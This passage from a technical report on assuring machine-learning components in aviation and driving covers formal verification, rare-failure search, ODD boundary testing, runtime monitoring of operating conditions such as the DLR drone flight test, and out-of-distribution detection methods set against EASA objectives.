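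Reluplex, an early tool of this kind, avoids examining most of the patterns. Its developers used it to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. However, Christensen and colleagues point out that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. Reachability tools are faster because they calculate a region that is certain to contain every possible output. This region is usually too large, so it may include a forbidden output that no real input would cause, and the result is then inconclusive. EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness, but its 2024 guidance describes them as limited to local evaluations. Formal methods can also help testers by finding inputs that cause errors.

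Christensen and colleagues took a more direct route with VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart. The networks compress tables of correct advice, so the researchers could compare the two at every point on the tables' grid:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points with wrong advice | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
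| Size of the corrected system | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A second, smaller lookup table stores the correct advice for every point that the networks got wrong, and the system consults it first. This combination, called a safety net, reproduces the original advice at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that it satisfies Objective LM-04 because the generalisation gap over the grid is exactly zero.

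The guarantee covers only conditions at the grid points. The system rounds actual conditions to the nearest point, and the vertical points are 1,000 ft apart for altitude differences above 3,000 ft. It would therefore round a difference of 4,600 ft to 5,000 ft, and the applicant would have to show separately that such rounding is safe. Exact agreement with the original table is also not evidence that the table gives good advice.

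A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than either safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full-scale system would have about 1.2 billion points in each horizontal subsystem. A network might save more space at that scale, but nobody has yet shown this. The method can't be used for the runway detector because no one can list every possible image and its correct answer.

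### Searching for rare failures

Random testing spends nearly all its effort on easy cases. Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages. Suppose a failure means that two aircraft pass within 100 ft of each other vertically. Engineers first simulate 1,000 random encounters and find that, say, the closest 10% come within 900 ft. They make small random changes to those 100 encounters and keep only results that are still within 900 ft, until they have 1,000 of them. The closest 10% of this new group might come within 600 ft. The engineers repeat the process until the threshold reaches 100 ft, and then multiply the shares:

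P(failure) = P(within 900 ft) × P(within 600 ft, given within 900 ft) × …

If this takes six stages with a share of 10% each, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The engineers need about 5,500 simulations, whereas random sampling would need about ten million to find ten failures. The rule for accepting changes also accounts for how common each encounter is in operation, so the failure probability still applies to real conditions.

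Höhndorf and colleagues, who had earlier used subset simulation for airline accidents, applied it to the ODDs of AI components in 2024. Stefani and colleagues report that Höhndorf's team combined the method with vine copulas to focus on realistic parameter combinations.

The method works best when failures lie close to near misses. If a detector fails on one odd pattern of tyre marks but performs perfectly on similar images, the search has no gradual worsening to follow. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of conditions. Because each stage starts from a few earlier encounters, the samples resemble each other and provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests.

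### Both sides of the boundary

For robustness, under Objective LM-13, EASA expects tests of edge and corner cases inside the ODD as well as out-of-distribution inputs. A useful way to organise them is to move one parameter across its limit in small steps. The table gives invented miss rates for two runway detectors whose ODD allows a bank angle of up to 10°:

| Bank angle | Detector A | Detector B |
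|---|---|---|
| 6° | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 9° | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| 10° (limit) | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 11° | 0.15% | 12% |
| 13° | 0.40% | 70% |

Both detectors meet a limit of 0.10% inside the ODD, and B is slightly better there. But if the bank-angle sensor can be wrong by 1°, an aircraft banked at 11° may appear to be within limits, and B would then miss the runway in 12% of images without triggering an alarm. The engineers would have to set B's alarm at a reading of 9°. A's performance declines gradually, so they have more room for error with it.

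Detecting a collapse in performance takes relatively few images. At a miss rate of 12%, 200 images should contain about 24 misses, whereas confirming the 0.10% limit at any step inside the ODD takes at least 3,000 images. The good results outside the ODD do not count towards the requirement, though they may help the developers decide where to extend the ODD later.

Performance can also collapse well inside the written limits, as it did with the larger cubes in Schäfer and Cichon's rail-yard tests. Engineers should therefore step through the whole range of a parameter and also test several parameters near their limits together, since a detector may work with a steep bank or a low sun but not both.

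### Retraining the model or shrinking the ODD

When the model fails its tests in a region of the ODD, developers should first check the labels. If the failures are real, they must improve the model or the sensor, or else shrink the ODD, as in the visibility example.

If the developers retrain the model on the test images it failed, it may simply memorise them. EASA warns that iterating in this way may invalidate the test set, so that the applicant needs a new, independent one. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, each round of retraining could require another 300,000 tests, so it is better to find most weaknesses on separate development data first.

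Shrinking the ODD leaves the model unchanged but creates a similar problem. Suppose a model fails four times in 300,000 tests, always in visibility below 4 km, and the developers respond by raising the ODD's minimum visibility to 4 km. If the remaining 285,000 tests contain no failures, the 3/*n* rule appears to support a failure rate below about 1 in 95,000. That figure is too optimistic because the developers chose the new limit to exclude the failures they had seen. They need fresh tests across the smaller ODD, with extra ones just above 4 km, where the next failures are most likely.

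## Monitoring operating conditions during use

Test results apply only while the component is inside its ODD, so the system has to check throughout operation that it is. Under Objective EXP-05, EASA expects applicants to design the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD's boundaries, in both range and distribution. An ODD monitor mainly checks ranges, which takes only one reading, such as a bank angle of 12° when the limit is 10°. Checking a distribution takes many readings. For example, if a tenth of the training approaches were in low sun but half of an airline's approaches are, no single flight breaks a limit, and the mismatch appears only in records from many flights.

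### A source and a rule for every parameter

Engineers first need a source of data for each parameter. The road standard ISO 34503 excludes monitoring requirements from its scope, so a correctly written ODD can contain conditions that no vehicle can measure. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta et al.) gives the example of a cobbled road, which is easy to specify but which a sensor may be unable to distinguish from concrete.

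For the runway detector, an invented monitor specification might look like this:

| ODD parameter | Source | Rule for "inside" | Oldest usable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank angle of up to 10° | Inertial sensor, accurate to 1° | Reading between −9° and 9° | 0.1 seconds |
| Visibility of at least 5 km | Airport weather report | Reported visibility of at least 6 km | 30 minutes |
| Daylight | Clock, date and position | Sun at least 10° above the horizon | 1 second |
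| Distinctive runway markings | Airport database | Runway on the approved list | 28 days |

Some conditions need a definition before software can check them. Torens, Gupta and colleagues use a "DETERMINE" statement, borrowed from an automotive ODD language, for this purpose. Their example defines light rain as a droplet size below one and a rain rate below two, but omits the units that a working monitor would need. Reviewers should validate these definitions along with the ODD, because a poor definition of light rain changes which conditions the ODD covers even if its wording stays the same.

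### Missing readings and the overall status

If a sensor fails or was never installed, nobody can determine whether the component is inside its ODD, and Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the component cannot then be used safely. A monitor therefore needs to classify each parameter as inside, outside or unknown. The simplest way to combine these results is to report "inside" only if every parameter is inside, "outside" if any parameter is outside, and "unknown" otherwise. Both "outside" and "unknown" should trigger an alarm, but distinguishing them helps maintenance staff find a broken sensor.

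A brief gap in the data need not trigger an alarm if the parameter cannot change much in that time. Suppose the last bank angle reading was 6°, the alarm triggers at 9°, and the aircraft rolls at no more than 5° per second. The monitor can rely on the old reading for 0.6 seconds. A sensor that keeps sending the same plausible value is more dangerous than one that sends nothing, and detecting this fault usually requires a second source.

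Strict rules treat every source as either right or missing. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) also considers a Bayesian network, which combines uncertain evidence into a probability that the vehicle is outside its ODD. The network uses failure rates from earlier testing, and one version compares the lane markings and landmarks the vehicle detects with those on a map. This approach can tolerate one unreliable source, but an assessor has to review the probabilities as well as the limits.

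### The DLR flight test

In October 2022, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested an ODD monitor on a six-rotor drone that stood in for an air taxi. A neural network searched images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing site, so that the aircraft would not land on them. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, based the ODD on the available training data and engineering judgement:

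| Condition | System (OD) | Person detector (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones of the airfield, depending on the phase of the mission |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No separate limit |

A sub-monitor checked each of the first four conditions. Satellite positioning gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the height monitor subtracted the terrain height on a stored map to get the height above the ground. The area monitor also replaced a check of the image background, because the researchers could expect plain surroundings inside the airfield, while outside it the camera would also capture trees, streets, cars and houses.

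A separate monitor checked properties of the image such as its brightness. A "safety switch" treated the network's detections as trustworthy only if both monitors found no problem. An operator on the ground saw the detections and the monitors' results on a video stream. The software that supplied the sensor data was not stable enough to fly the drone, so the team ran it on a second flight controller that did not steer the drone.

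Torens, Gupta and colleagues automated most of the work of turning a written ODD into monitoring rules. An engineer enters the limits in a graphical model of the ODD, which their tool exports as a YAML text file. A script then turns each limit into a "trigger" in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. The engineer still has to match each ODD parameter to a field in the aircraft's records by hand, which is the step where mistakes are most likely.

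The ODD allows the drone to fly 20 to 50 m above the ground, but its log gives altitude in millimetres above sea level, so the monitor needs both a unit conversion and an offset for ground level. The published triggers fire below 200 m and above 230 m, which implies that the ground is at 180 m. If the engineer forgot to convert the units, an altitude of 210 m would appear as 210,000 and the alarm would sound constantly, so somebody would notice. An offset that was 10 m too high would be harder to notice, because the drone could climb to 60 m above the ground without triggering an alarm. The researchers' alternative is to treat the first altitude in the log as zero, but this gives the wrong height if the landing site is higher or lower than the take-off point.

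The camera angle has similar problems. Instead of limiting it directly, this version of the ODD limits pitch and roll to 10° each, so a drone at both limits would tilt its camera about 14° from vertical without triggering an alarm. One of the two log files that the researchers list as sources contains attitude "setpoints". A setpoint is normally the controller's target angle, which may differ from the aircraft's actual angle in a gust.

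The researchers checked the generated rules against logs from the drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737 that a script pushed beyond its limits. The monitor detected violations, but the researchers do not report how many it missed or how many alarms were false.

The drone made twelve flights along the same route, with mannequins in place of people on all but the first. Six flights stayed within the limits on height, speed and camera angle, and the other six broke at least one by design. The camera recorded 6,993 images, and the researchers hand-labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 mannequins.

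| Measure | All labelled images | Labelled images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of mannequins detected) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The ODD clearly separates conditions where the detector works well from those where it works badly. But the size of the improvement depends on the mix of flights, and would be smaller for a drone that rarely left its ODD. Even inside the ODD, the detector missed about one mannequin in eight, and monitoring operating conditions cannot correct those misses.

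The flights also provide little evidence about whether the limits are in the right places. The planned speeds were 5 and 15 m/s, the camera pointed straight down, 45° forward or 45° backward, and no flight was planned between 40 and 80 m. The detector might therefore fail at 9 m/s or still work at 70 m. Only the lower height limit had flights close to it, at 10, 15 and 20 m. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot either, so the test did not show whether an alarm would stop a landing.

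### A margin for sensor error

The runway detector's alarm at 9° of bank allows for a sensor that is wrong by at most 1°, but many sensors have no fixed maximum error. Suppose an automated road vehicle's ODD requires visibility of at least 200 m, and the vehicle's estimate has a standard error of 20 m. If the alarm is at 200 m and the true visibility is exactly 200 m, half of the readings will be too high. To accept only 5% of readings at that visibility, the engineers need a margin of 1.645 standard errors, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero:

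alarm limit = 200 + 1.645 × 20 ≈ 233 m.

The chance of accepting a reading then depends on the true visibility:

| True visibility | Inside the ODD? | Chance that the monitor accepts a reading |
|---|---|---|
| 180 m | No | 0.4% |
| 200 m | Yes, at the limit | 5% |
| 220 m | Yes | 26% |
| 233 m | Yes | 50% |
| 250 m | Yes | 80% |
| 266 m | Yes | 95% |
| 300 m | Yes | More than 99.9% |

The margin makes the system less available. If visibility is spread evenly between 100 and 400 m, the options compare as follows:

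| Standard error | Alarm limit | Time below 200 m wrongly accepted | Time above 200 m accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 200 m (no margin) | 8% | 96% |
| 20 m | 233 m | 0.4% | 83% |
| 10 m | 216 m | 0.2% | 92% |

A better sensor therefore improves both safety and availability. The loss of availability is much greater on roads where visibility is often only just good enough. If visibility were spread evenly between 200 and 260 m, the monitor with the 233 m limit would accept less than half of the readings, even though all of them were inside the ODD.

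Engineers should measure the standard error in fog near the 200 m limit, because an average over all weather could be misleading. They also need to check whether the sensor tends to read too high or too low. If it reads 15 m too high on average, the monitor with the 233 m limit will accept about 19% of readings at a true 200 m instead of 5%.

### Separate limits for leaving and returning

The 5% applies to each reading, and a monitor takes many. With one reading per second and independent errors, there is about a 95% chance that at least one reading in a minute passes when the true value is 200 m. If a single passing reading can switch the component back on, the margin provides much less protection than it appears to.

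The status will also flicker when conditions are close to the alarm limit. At a true visibility of 233 m, each reading is equally likely to fall on either side of the limit, so the status changes about 30 times a minute. This could happen in a case like the DLR's third flight, which was planned at exactly the minimum height of 20 m.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter limit for returning to the ODD than for leaving it. The table shows the number of status changes at the worst visibility for each pair of limits, which is halfway between them:

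| Alarm below | Return above | Status changes per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 233 m | 233 m | 30 |
| 233 m | 273 m | About 10 |
| 233 m | 313 m | About 1.4 |

A wide gap between the alarm and return limits keeps the component switched off in conditions that it could handle. Engineers can use a narrower gap if they also require several good readings in a row before switching the component back on. With a return limit of 273 m and a true visibility of 253 m, each reading has a 16% chance of passing, so ten in a row would almost never pass by chance. Delaying the alarm in the same way would be a mistake, because the component would stay in use for several seconds after leaving its ODD.

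Neither remedy helps much with persistent errors. A dirty sensor window can make every reading wrong for an hour, so ten readings in a row are no more reliable than one.

### Conditions beyond the vehicle's sensors

Some conditions come within range of a vehicle's sensors too late for a gradual response. CEDR (2022), the association of European national road authorities, lists planned roadworks, black ice and obstructions beyond the line of sight. Roadside sensors, weather services and other vehicles can report these conditions, but the reports take time to arrive. Traficom (2023), the Finnish transport agency, presented quality targets from a CEDR research project. The last row of the table adds the distance a vehicle covers at 120 km/h before the first report is due.

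| | Traffic jam | Bad weather | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability of the data | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Start reported within | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Data refreshed within | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Distance before the first report | 4 km | 10 km | 4 km |

The target for the data transfer itself is under 100 milliseconds, during which the vehicle travels about 3 m. A faster network would make little difference, because most of the permitted delay is for detecting and reporting the event. A service that meets every target could still be unavailable for about 14 minutes a day, so the monitor needs a maximum age for each kind of report and a rule for what to do when no report arrives.

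A server can evaluate the ODD and send the vehicle only the result. In the NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026), a standard for digital maps, the server marks each road or lane as "ALLOWED" or "PROHIBITED" for a particular driving system. The marking can depend on the time of day, which is useful for lanes that change direction. The vehicle cannot activate the system on a prohibited road, and it must complete its own sensor check before activating the system on an allowed one.

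This division reduces the software in the vehicle and lets the server use reports from the whole fleet. However, the vehicle's check can correct a wrong "ALLOWED" only for conditions the vehicle can sense. If the server misses black ice and the vehicle cannot detect it, both checks will pass.

### Predicting an exit

An alarm at the boundary may leave too little time for a driver or pilot to take over. The time to reach a fixed boundary is easy to predict. A vehicle travelling at 120 km/h will reach roadworks 4 km ahead in two minutes.

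Changing conditions are harder to monitor. If visibility is 400 m and falling by 20 m per minute, it will reach the 233 m limit in a little over eight minutes, but the monitor has to estimate the rate of fall from noisy readings. If each reading has a standard error of 20 m, a rate calculated from two readings one second apart is typically wrong by 28 m per second, which makes it useless. Fitting a straight line to five minutes of readings, taken once per second, reduces the error to less than 1 m per minute if the fall is steady and the errors are independent. This method works for gathering fog but is too slow for a sudden snow shower.

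The DLR's ODD model allows engineers to add warning limits inside the alarm limits. The drone's warning limits are at 25 and 45 m, each 5 m inside the permitted range. A drone climbing at 1 m/s would get five seconds' warning before the upper limit, but at 5 m/s it would get only one. Basing the warning on the time left before the limit therefore makes more sense, with that time set by how long the pilot or backup system needs. Torens and colleagues note that ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time monitoring in aviation, leaves the choice of switching thresholds to the designer.

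### Limits that depend on the conditions

A vehicle can also become unsafe while moving between two sets of conditions that it can handle. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* describes a car that is following another at a safe distance when the weather changes. The safe distance depends on how hard each car can brake. If both cars travel at speed *v*, a simplified version is

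*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*c*),

where *t* is the rear car's response time, *b* the weakest braking to expect from the rear car, and *c* the strongest braking to expect from the front car. The figures below are invented, for a speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a response time of one second:

| Weather | Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 49 m |
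| Snow | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 105 m |

German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 54 m here. That is enough in clear weather but about half what the car needs in snow. If the rear car slows by 1 m/s² while the front car keeps its speed, the rear car reaches a safe distance again after about three seconds. If the front car brakes hard before then, the cars may collide.

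The Fraunhofer researchers therefore set two thresholds, one for the braking capacity the car needs during the transition and one for the time it takes to become safe again. These determine whether the car may continue or must perform a fail-safe manoeuvre. The monitor has to check the distance to the car ahead as well as the weather, even if the ODD permits both clear weather and snow.

In driving simulations, Salvi, Weiß and colleagues (2022) compared an abrupt switch between the two sets of braking figures with a gradual one, and found that the gradual switch can avoid violations of the safety model. However, a distance that satisfies the model may not be safe on the actual road. If the road becomes slippery at once but the software takes ten seconds to adjust its braking figures, the calculated distance will be too short for most of that time. A gradual switch is safest if it starts before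 the snow, which requires a forecast or a report from further along the road.

### Why rules are easier to verify

The drone's numerical limits require seven comparisons, two each for height, pitch and roll, and one for speed. An engineer can run 21 tests to check all seven just below, at and just above their limits, add cases for missing data, and read every rule in a few minutes. A learned monitor that uses images to detect whether the drone is inside its ODD would have an ODD of its own and would need far more evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that it misses fewer than 1% of cases would take about 300 independent examples of each kind of condition, with no misses.

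This advantage covers only the rules. If a neural network estimates the visibility, the monitor is partly learned, and although the comparison with 233 m is easy to verify, the estimate is not. Engineers also have to test the sensors, the unit conversions and the matching of parameters to data fields. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) proposes running the monitor during simulations and using the results to refine the ODD, which is one way to find mistakes in the limits early.

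Rules can describe whole traffic situations as well as ranges of values. Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, in *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, check traffic against a catalogue of formal descriptions, such as "the vehicle is in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway with no other car in range". If a situation matches no description, the vehicle records it as new so that experts can decide whether to add it to the catalogue. Each result is easy to explain because an engineer can see which description matched. However, writing the descriptions takes experts' time, and the researchers have tried the method only in simulation, with a catalogue of three descriptions. The method also ignores conditions that the descriptions omit, so the motorway description above would match even if the road were icy.

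Another approach learns the limits but keeps them readable. *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features* (Salvi, Weiß and Trapp, 2024) uses data to find the conditions in which a driving function meets its requirements, and expresses them as statements that people can read and a monitor can check. For a lane-change assistant, the paper reports a 55% improvement in scalability, which allowed the assistant to be used in a broader ODD. The resulting monitor is as easy to inspect as a handwritten one, but engineers still need independent tests to show that the learned limits are safe.

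Even a perfect set of rules can't detect a problem that changes none of the monitored parameters, such as the image corruption in Dario and colleagues' tests. On the DLR's last flight, the team blurred the images by covering the camera lens with three layers of transparent tape. The drone's planned height, speed and camera angle were all within limits, so only a check on the images could have detected the blur.

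## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and unreliable outputs

Even when an input satisfies every ODD rule, the model can fail on it for several reasons, such as the taped-over lens on the DLR's last flight. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the causes of failure using the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, so a rule on location can exclude it. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the developers may have too few images of it for the model to learn. The model may also fail on a sign with plenty of images, because the training settings that gave the best overall score left it weak on that sign. Rules about roads, weather or speed can't separate these last two kinds of sign from the ones the model gets right, so a monitor has to examine the image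 itself, the model's internal signals or its outputs.

### Changes in appearance and changes in content

Images look different when the lens blurs, the light fades or the camera mounting vibrates. Researchers call this a covariate shift. If *x* is the image and *y* the correct answer, the distribution *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y*|*x*) stays the same. For example, a runway in haze is still a runway. Software can also cause such a shift. Hodge and colleagues mention a module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

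A change in content, or semantic shift, means that the image shows something new, such as construction vehicles on the runway or an object for which a classifier has no label. In the second case the classifier cannot be right, so rejecting the image is always correct. With a change in appearance, the right response depends on how far the change has gone. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a set of small photographs in steps and measured a classifier's accuracy:

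| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

Nothing in these figures marks the point at which the images become unfamiliar.

### Tolerance and rejection

Developers can deal with haze by training the runway detector on hazy images until it works on them, or by adding a monitor that recognises haze and rejects the image. Training keeps the system available in haze that the detector can tolerate, and the monitor protects the system when the haze exceeds that limit. The stability tests before release measure what the detector can tolerate, but they do not show whether the system would recognise an image beyond that limit.

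Making a network robust to changes in its inputs can conflict with detecting those changes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that designers build networks so that changes in appearance affect the output as little as possible. A monitor that uses the output to detect those changes therefore depends on a signal that the designers tried to remove. Li and colleagues also tested "outlier exposure", which trains a model to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images. It improved detection of most new kinds of object but reduced accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance by more than 10%.

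Developers should therefore decide whether the system should tolerate or reject each foreseeable change. Light haze is common, so the runway detector should probably tolerate it. A cracked lens is rare and unpredictable, so rejecting the input makes more sense.

### Limits on simple image properties

The simplest input monitor reduces an image to a few numbers. Dario and colleagues use brightness, saturation (how vivid the colours are), the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixels are. If a share *pₖ* of the pixels has grey level *k*, the entropy is

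*H* = −Σ *pₖ* × log₂ *pₖ*.

A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0 bits, an image that is half black and half white has 1 bit, and an image that uses 256 grey levels equally has 8 bits. Fog makes pixels more alike and softens outlines, so it tends to lower both the entropy and the number of edges.

Engineers calculate each property for all the training images and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities with a minimum and a maximum, to its values. They set limits at extreme quantiles, for example to exclude the lowest and highest 1%. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if any property is outside its limits. With these example limits, the monitor would reject 2% of ordinary images if it checked one property, and about 7.8% (1 − 0.98⁴) if it checked four independent properties.

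An assessor can review the eight limits in a minute, and the monitor does not depend on the network. In the runway experiment, it caught nearly all the errors caused by heavy noise, but it also rejected many images that the detector had handled correctly. It is nearly useless for detecting changes in content, because a photograph of a motorway can have the same four values as one of a runway.

### Distance to the training features

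Before a network produces an answer, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features. Distance methods compare these features with those of the training images. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely each feature varies and which features vary together:

*D*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*),

where *z* is the new image's list of features, *μ* the average list in training, and Σ the covariance matrix. If the model has several classes, the monitor uses the distance to the nearest class average.

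Suppose the runway detector had only two features, one for long straight edges and one for painted markings. In training, each has an average of 5 and a variance of 4. Their covariance is 3, because images with clear edges usually have clear markings as well. Inverting the matrix gives

*D*² = (4*a*² − 6*ab* + 4*b*²) / 7,

where *a* and *b* are the two features' differences from 5. Here are two new images:

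| Image | Edges, markings | *a*, *b* | Straight-line distance | *D*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, close and clear | 7, 7 | 2, 2 | 2.8 | (16 − 24 + 16) / 7 = 1.1 |
| Motorway | 7, 3 | 2, −2 | 2.8 | (16 + 24 + 16) / 7 = 8.0 |

If the features follow a bell curve, *D*² exceeds 6.0 for only 5% of ordinary images. A limit of 6.0 would therefore accept the runway and reject the motorway, although both are the same straight-line distance from the average. The motorway has a higher *D*² because it combines strong edges with weak markings, which rarely occur together.

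Real networks have far more features. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) uses 2,048, so its covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. The data cannot determine that many entries reliably, so the method blends the matrix with a much simpler one.

A nearest-neighbour monitor instead measures the distance from each new image to the *k*th closest training image. This helps when the training images form separate groups, such as midday and late afternoon, because their overall average may lie in the empty space between the groups. The Mahalanobis distance is smallest at that average, even though the nearest training images are far away. However, the aircraft has to store the training features and search them for every image.

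Neither method can use a difference that the network never learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped.

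### Confidence and energy scores

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score *sₖ* for each class *k*. The softmax formula converts these scores into shares that add up to one:

*pₖ* = exp(*sₖ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*).

The simplest confidence monitor rejects an image if the largest share is below a threshold. The energy method uses ln Σ exp(*sⱼ*) instead, which reflects the overall size of the scores. Suppose one image scores 10 for "runway" and 8 for "taxiway", and another scores 2 and 0. The largest share is 88% for both images, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The energy method gives 10.1 for the first and 2.1 for the second, so it can reject an image with low scores for both classes.

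(Some papers put a minus sign in front of the energy formula, which reverses the direction of the threshold.)

Both methods can confuse uncertainty about the label with unfamiliarity. A photograph of two known objects may be familiar and still get an uncertain label. Confidence-based methods can also miss unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that these methods could not distinguish pictures of stripes from ordinary photographs. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

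### Patterns in the model's internal signals

To build a box monitor, designers run the network on its training images, keep the internal signals from correct answers, and sort them into groups of similar examples. For each group, they store the minimum and maximum of every signal, which define a box in many dimensions. In operation, the monitor accepts an answer if the signals that produced it fall inside at least one box.

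In the two-feature example, a single box from 1 to 9 on both features would accept the motorway at (7, 3). Two smaller boxes, from 1 to 5.5 and from 4.5 to 9 on both features, would reject it. More boxes fit the data more closely but leave more gaps where ordinary images can fall.

Guérin and colleagues showed why designers should leave out training images that the network misclassifies. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images, but these were often outliers that made the boxes much larger. Removing such images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

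Most internal signals have no obvious meaning, so an engineer cannot say why a value is suspicious. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) try to make these signals readable for a model that locates four points on a runway. They break the signals down into 512 recurring patterns and class a pattern as "content" if it behaves the same way across the four image sources in LARD 2.0. Runway edges should qualify, but the colour style of one simulator should not. A simple classifier then uses the patterns present in an image to judge whether the model has found enough of the runway to be trusted. It reaches an AUROC of 0.96 with only 34 patterns, most of them content. The result is promising, but the test set was artificial and came from the same collection of images.

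A monitor that examines detections cannot flag a runway that the detector missed, because there is no box to examine. The system needs a separate rule for that case, such as an alarm when the detector finds no runway where the navigation data place one.

### Ensembles and conformal prediction

An ensemble consists of several models trained on the same task from different random starts. If they disagree, the answer is doubtful. For classifiers, designers can measure disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose one model gives an image a 90% chance of showing a runway and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both models give 50%, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero, which means the image itself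 is ambiguous.

For the runway detector, the spread of the predicted box edges serves the same purpose. Running five models takes about five times the computing power of running one. Models trained on the same images can also all make the same mistake. Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to turn any score into a statement with a known error rate. Suppose developers compare the detector's boxes with the correct ones on 999 held-out images and sort the edge errors by size. If the 950th smallest error is 2.4 pixels, a margin of 2.4 pixels will contain the error on a new image with at least 95% probability. This guarantee requires the new image to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and the 95% is an average over easy and hard images. Developers often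 scale the margin by an estimate of each image's difficulty, such as the spread of an ensemble's predictions, because a fixed margin does not show which images are hard.

The same idea works for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If a low score *S* is suspicious and *n* familiar examples have scores *rᵢ*, the new input's rank is

*u* = (1 + number of *rᵢ* ≤ *S*) / (*n* + 1).

If nine of 999 examples score as low as the new input or lower, *u* is 10/1,000, or 1%. A monitor that raises an alarm at *u* ≤ 1% will reject at most 1% of familiar inputs, whatever the distribution of scores. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with 96% confidence, but the giraffe's rank was 0.2%. The 1% limit applies to false alarms, not to the number of unfamiliar inputs the monitor accepts.

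### Consistency between successive outputs

A runway cannot jump sideways or double in size between two video frames. Its apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance, so a box of width *w*₁ at distance *d*₁ should have a width of

*w*₂ = *w*₁ × *d*₁ / *d*₂

at distance *d*₂. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s travels 7 m between images if the camera takes ten per second. Between 2,000 m and 1,993 m, a 60-pixel box should grow to about 60.2 pixels. If it grows to 75, at least one of the two boxes is wrong. The distances have to come from another source, such as satellite positioning, because a distance calculated from the box would always agree with it.

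Similar rules can catch an object that vanishes for a single frame or a label that switches back and forth. They take little compute and are easy to explain, but they miss errors that stay consistent from frame to frame. If the detector mistakes a taxiway for the runway throughout the approach, its box also grows smoothly, and only a comparison with the runway's known position would reveal the error.

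### Objectives EXP-04, EXP-06 and EXP-07

EASA has separate objectives for confidence and performance. Under Objective EXP-04, the applicant should design the system to indicate the level of confidence in the ML component's output, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty. Under EXP-07, the system should be able to monitor whether this confidence stays within the specified operational level. EXP-06 concerns whether the outputs stay within the component's specified performance limits. The examples in the table are invented.

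| Objective | Example for the runway detector | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Report a margin of error for every box edge | Conformal prediction, ensembles, calibrated confidence scores |
| EXP-07 | Raise an alarm if the margin exceeds three pixels | A threshold on the EXP-04 figure |
| EXP-06 | Raise an alarm if the calculated position is more than 30 m from the satellite position | Independent sensors, consistency checks |

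EXP-06 is the hardest to meet because the correct answer is unavailable during flight. An applicant can check only whether an output is plausible or agrees with another source. That source may not always be accurate enough, because if it were, the system might not need the camera.

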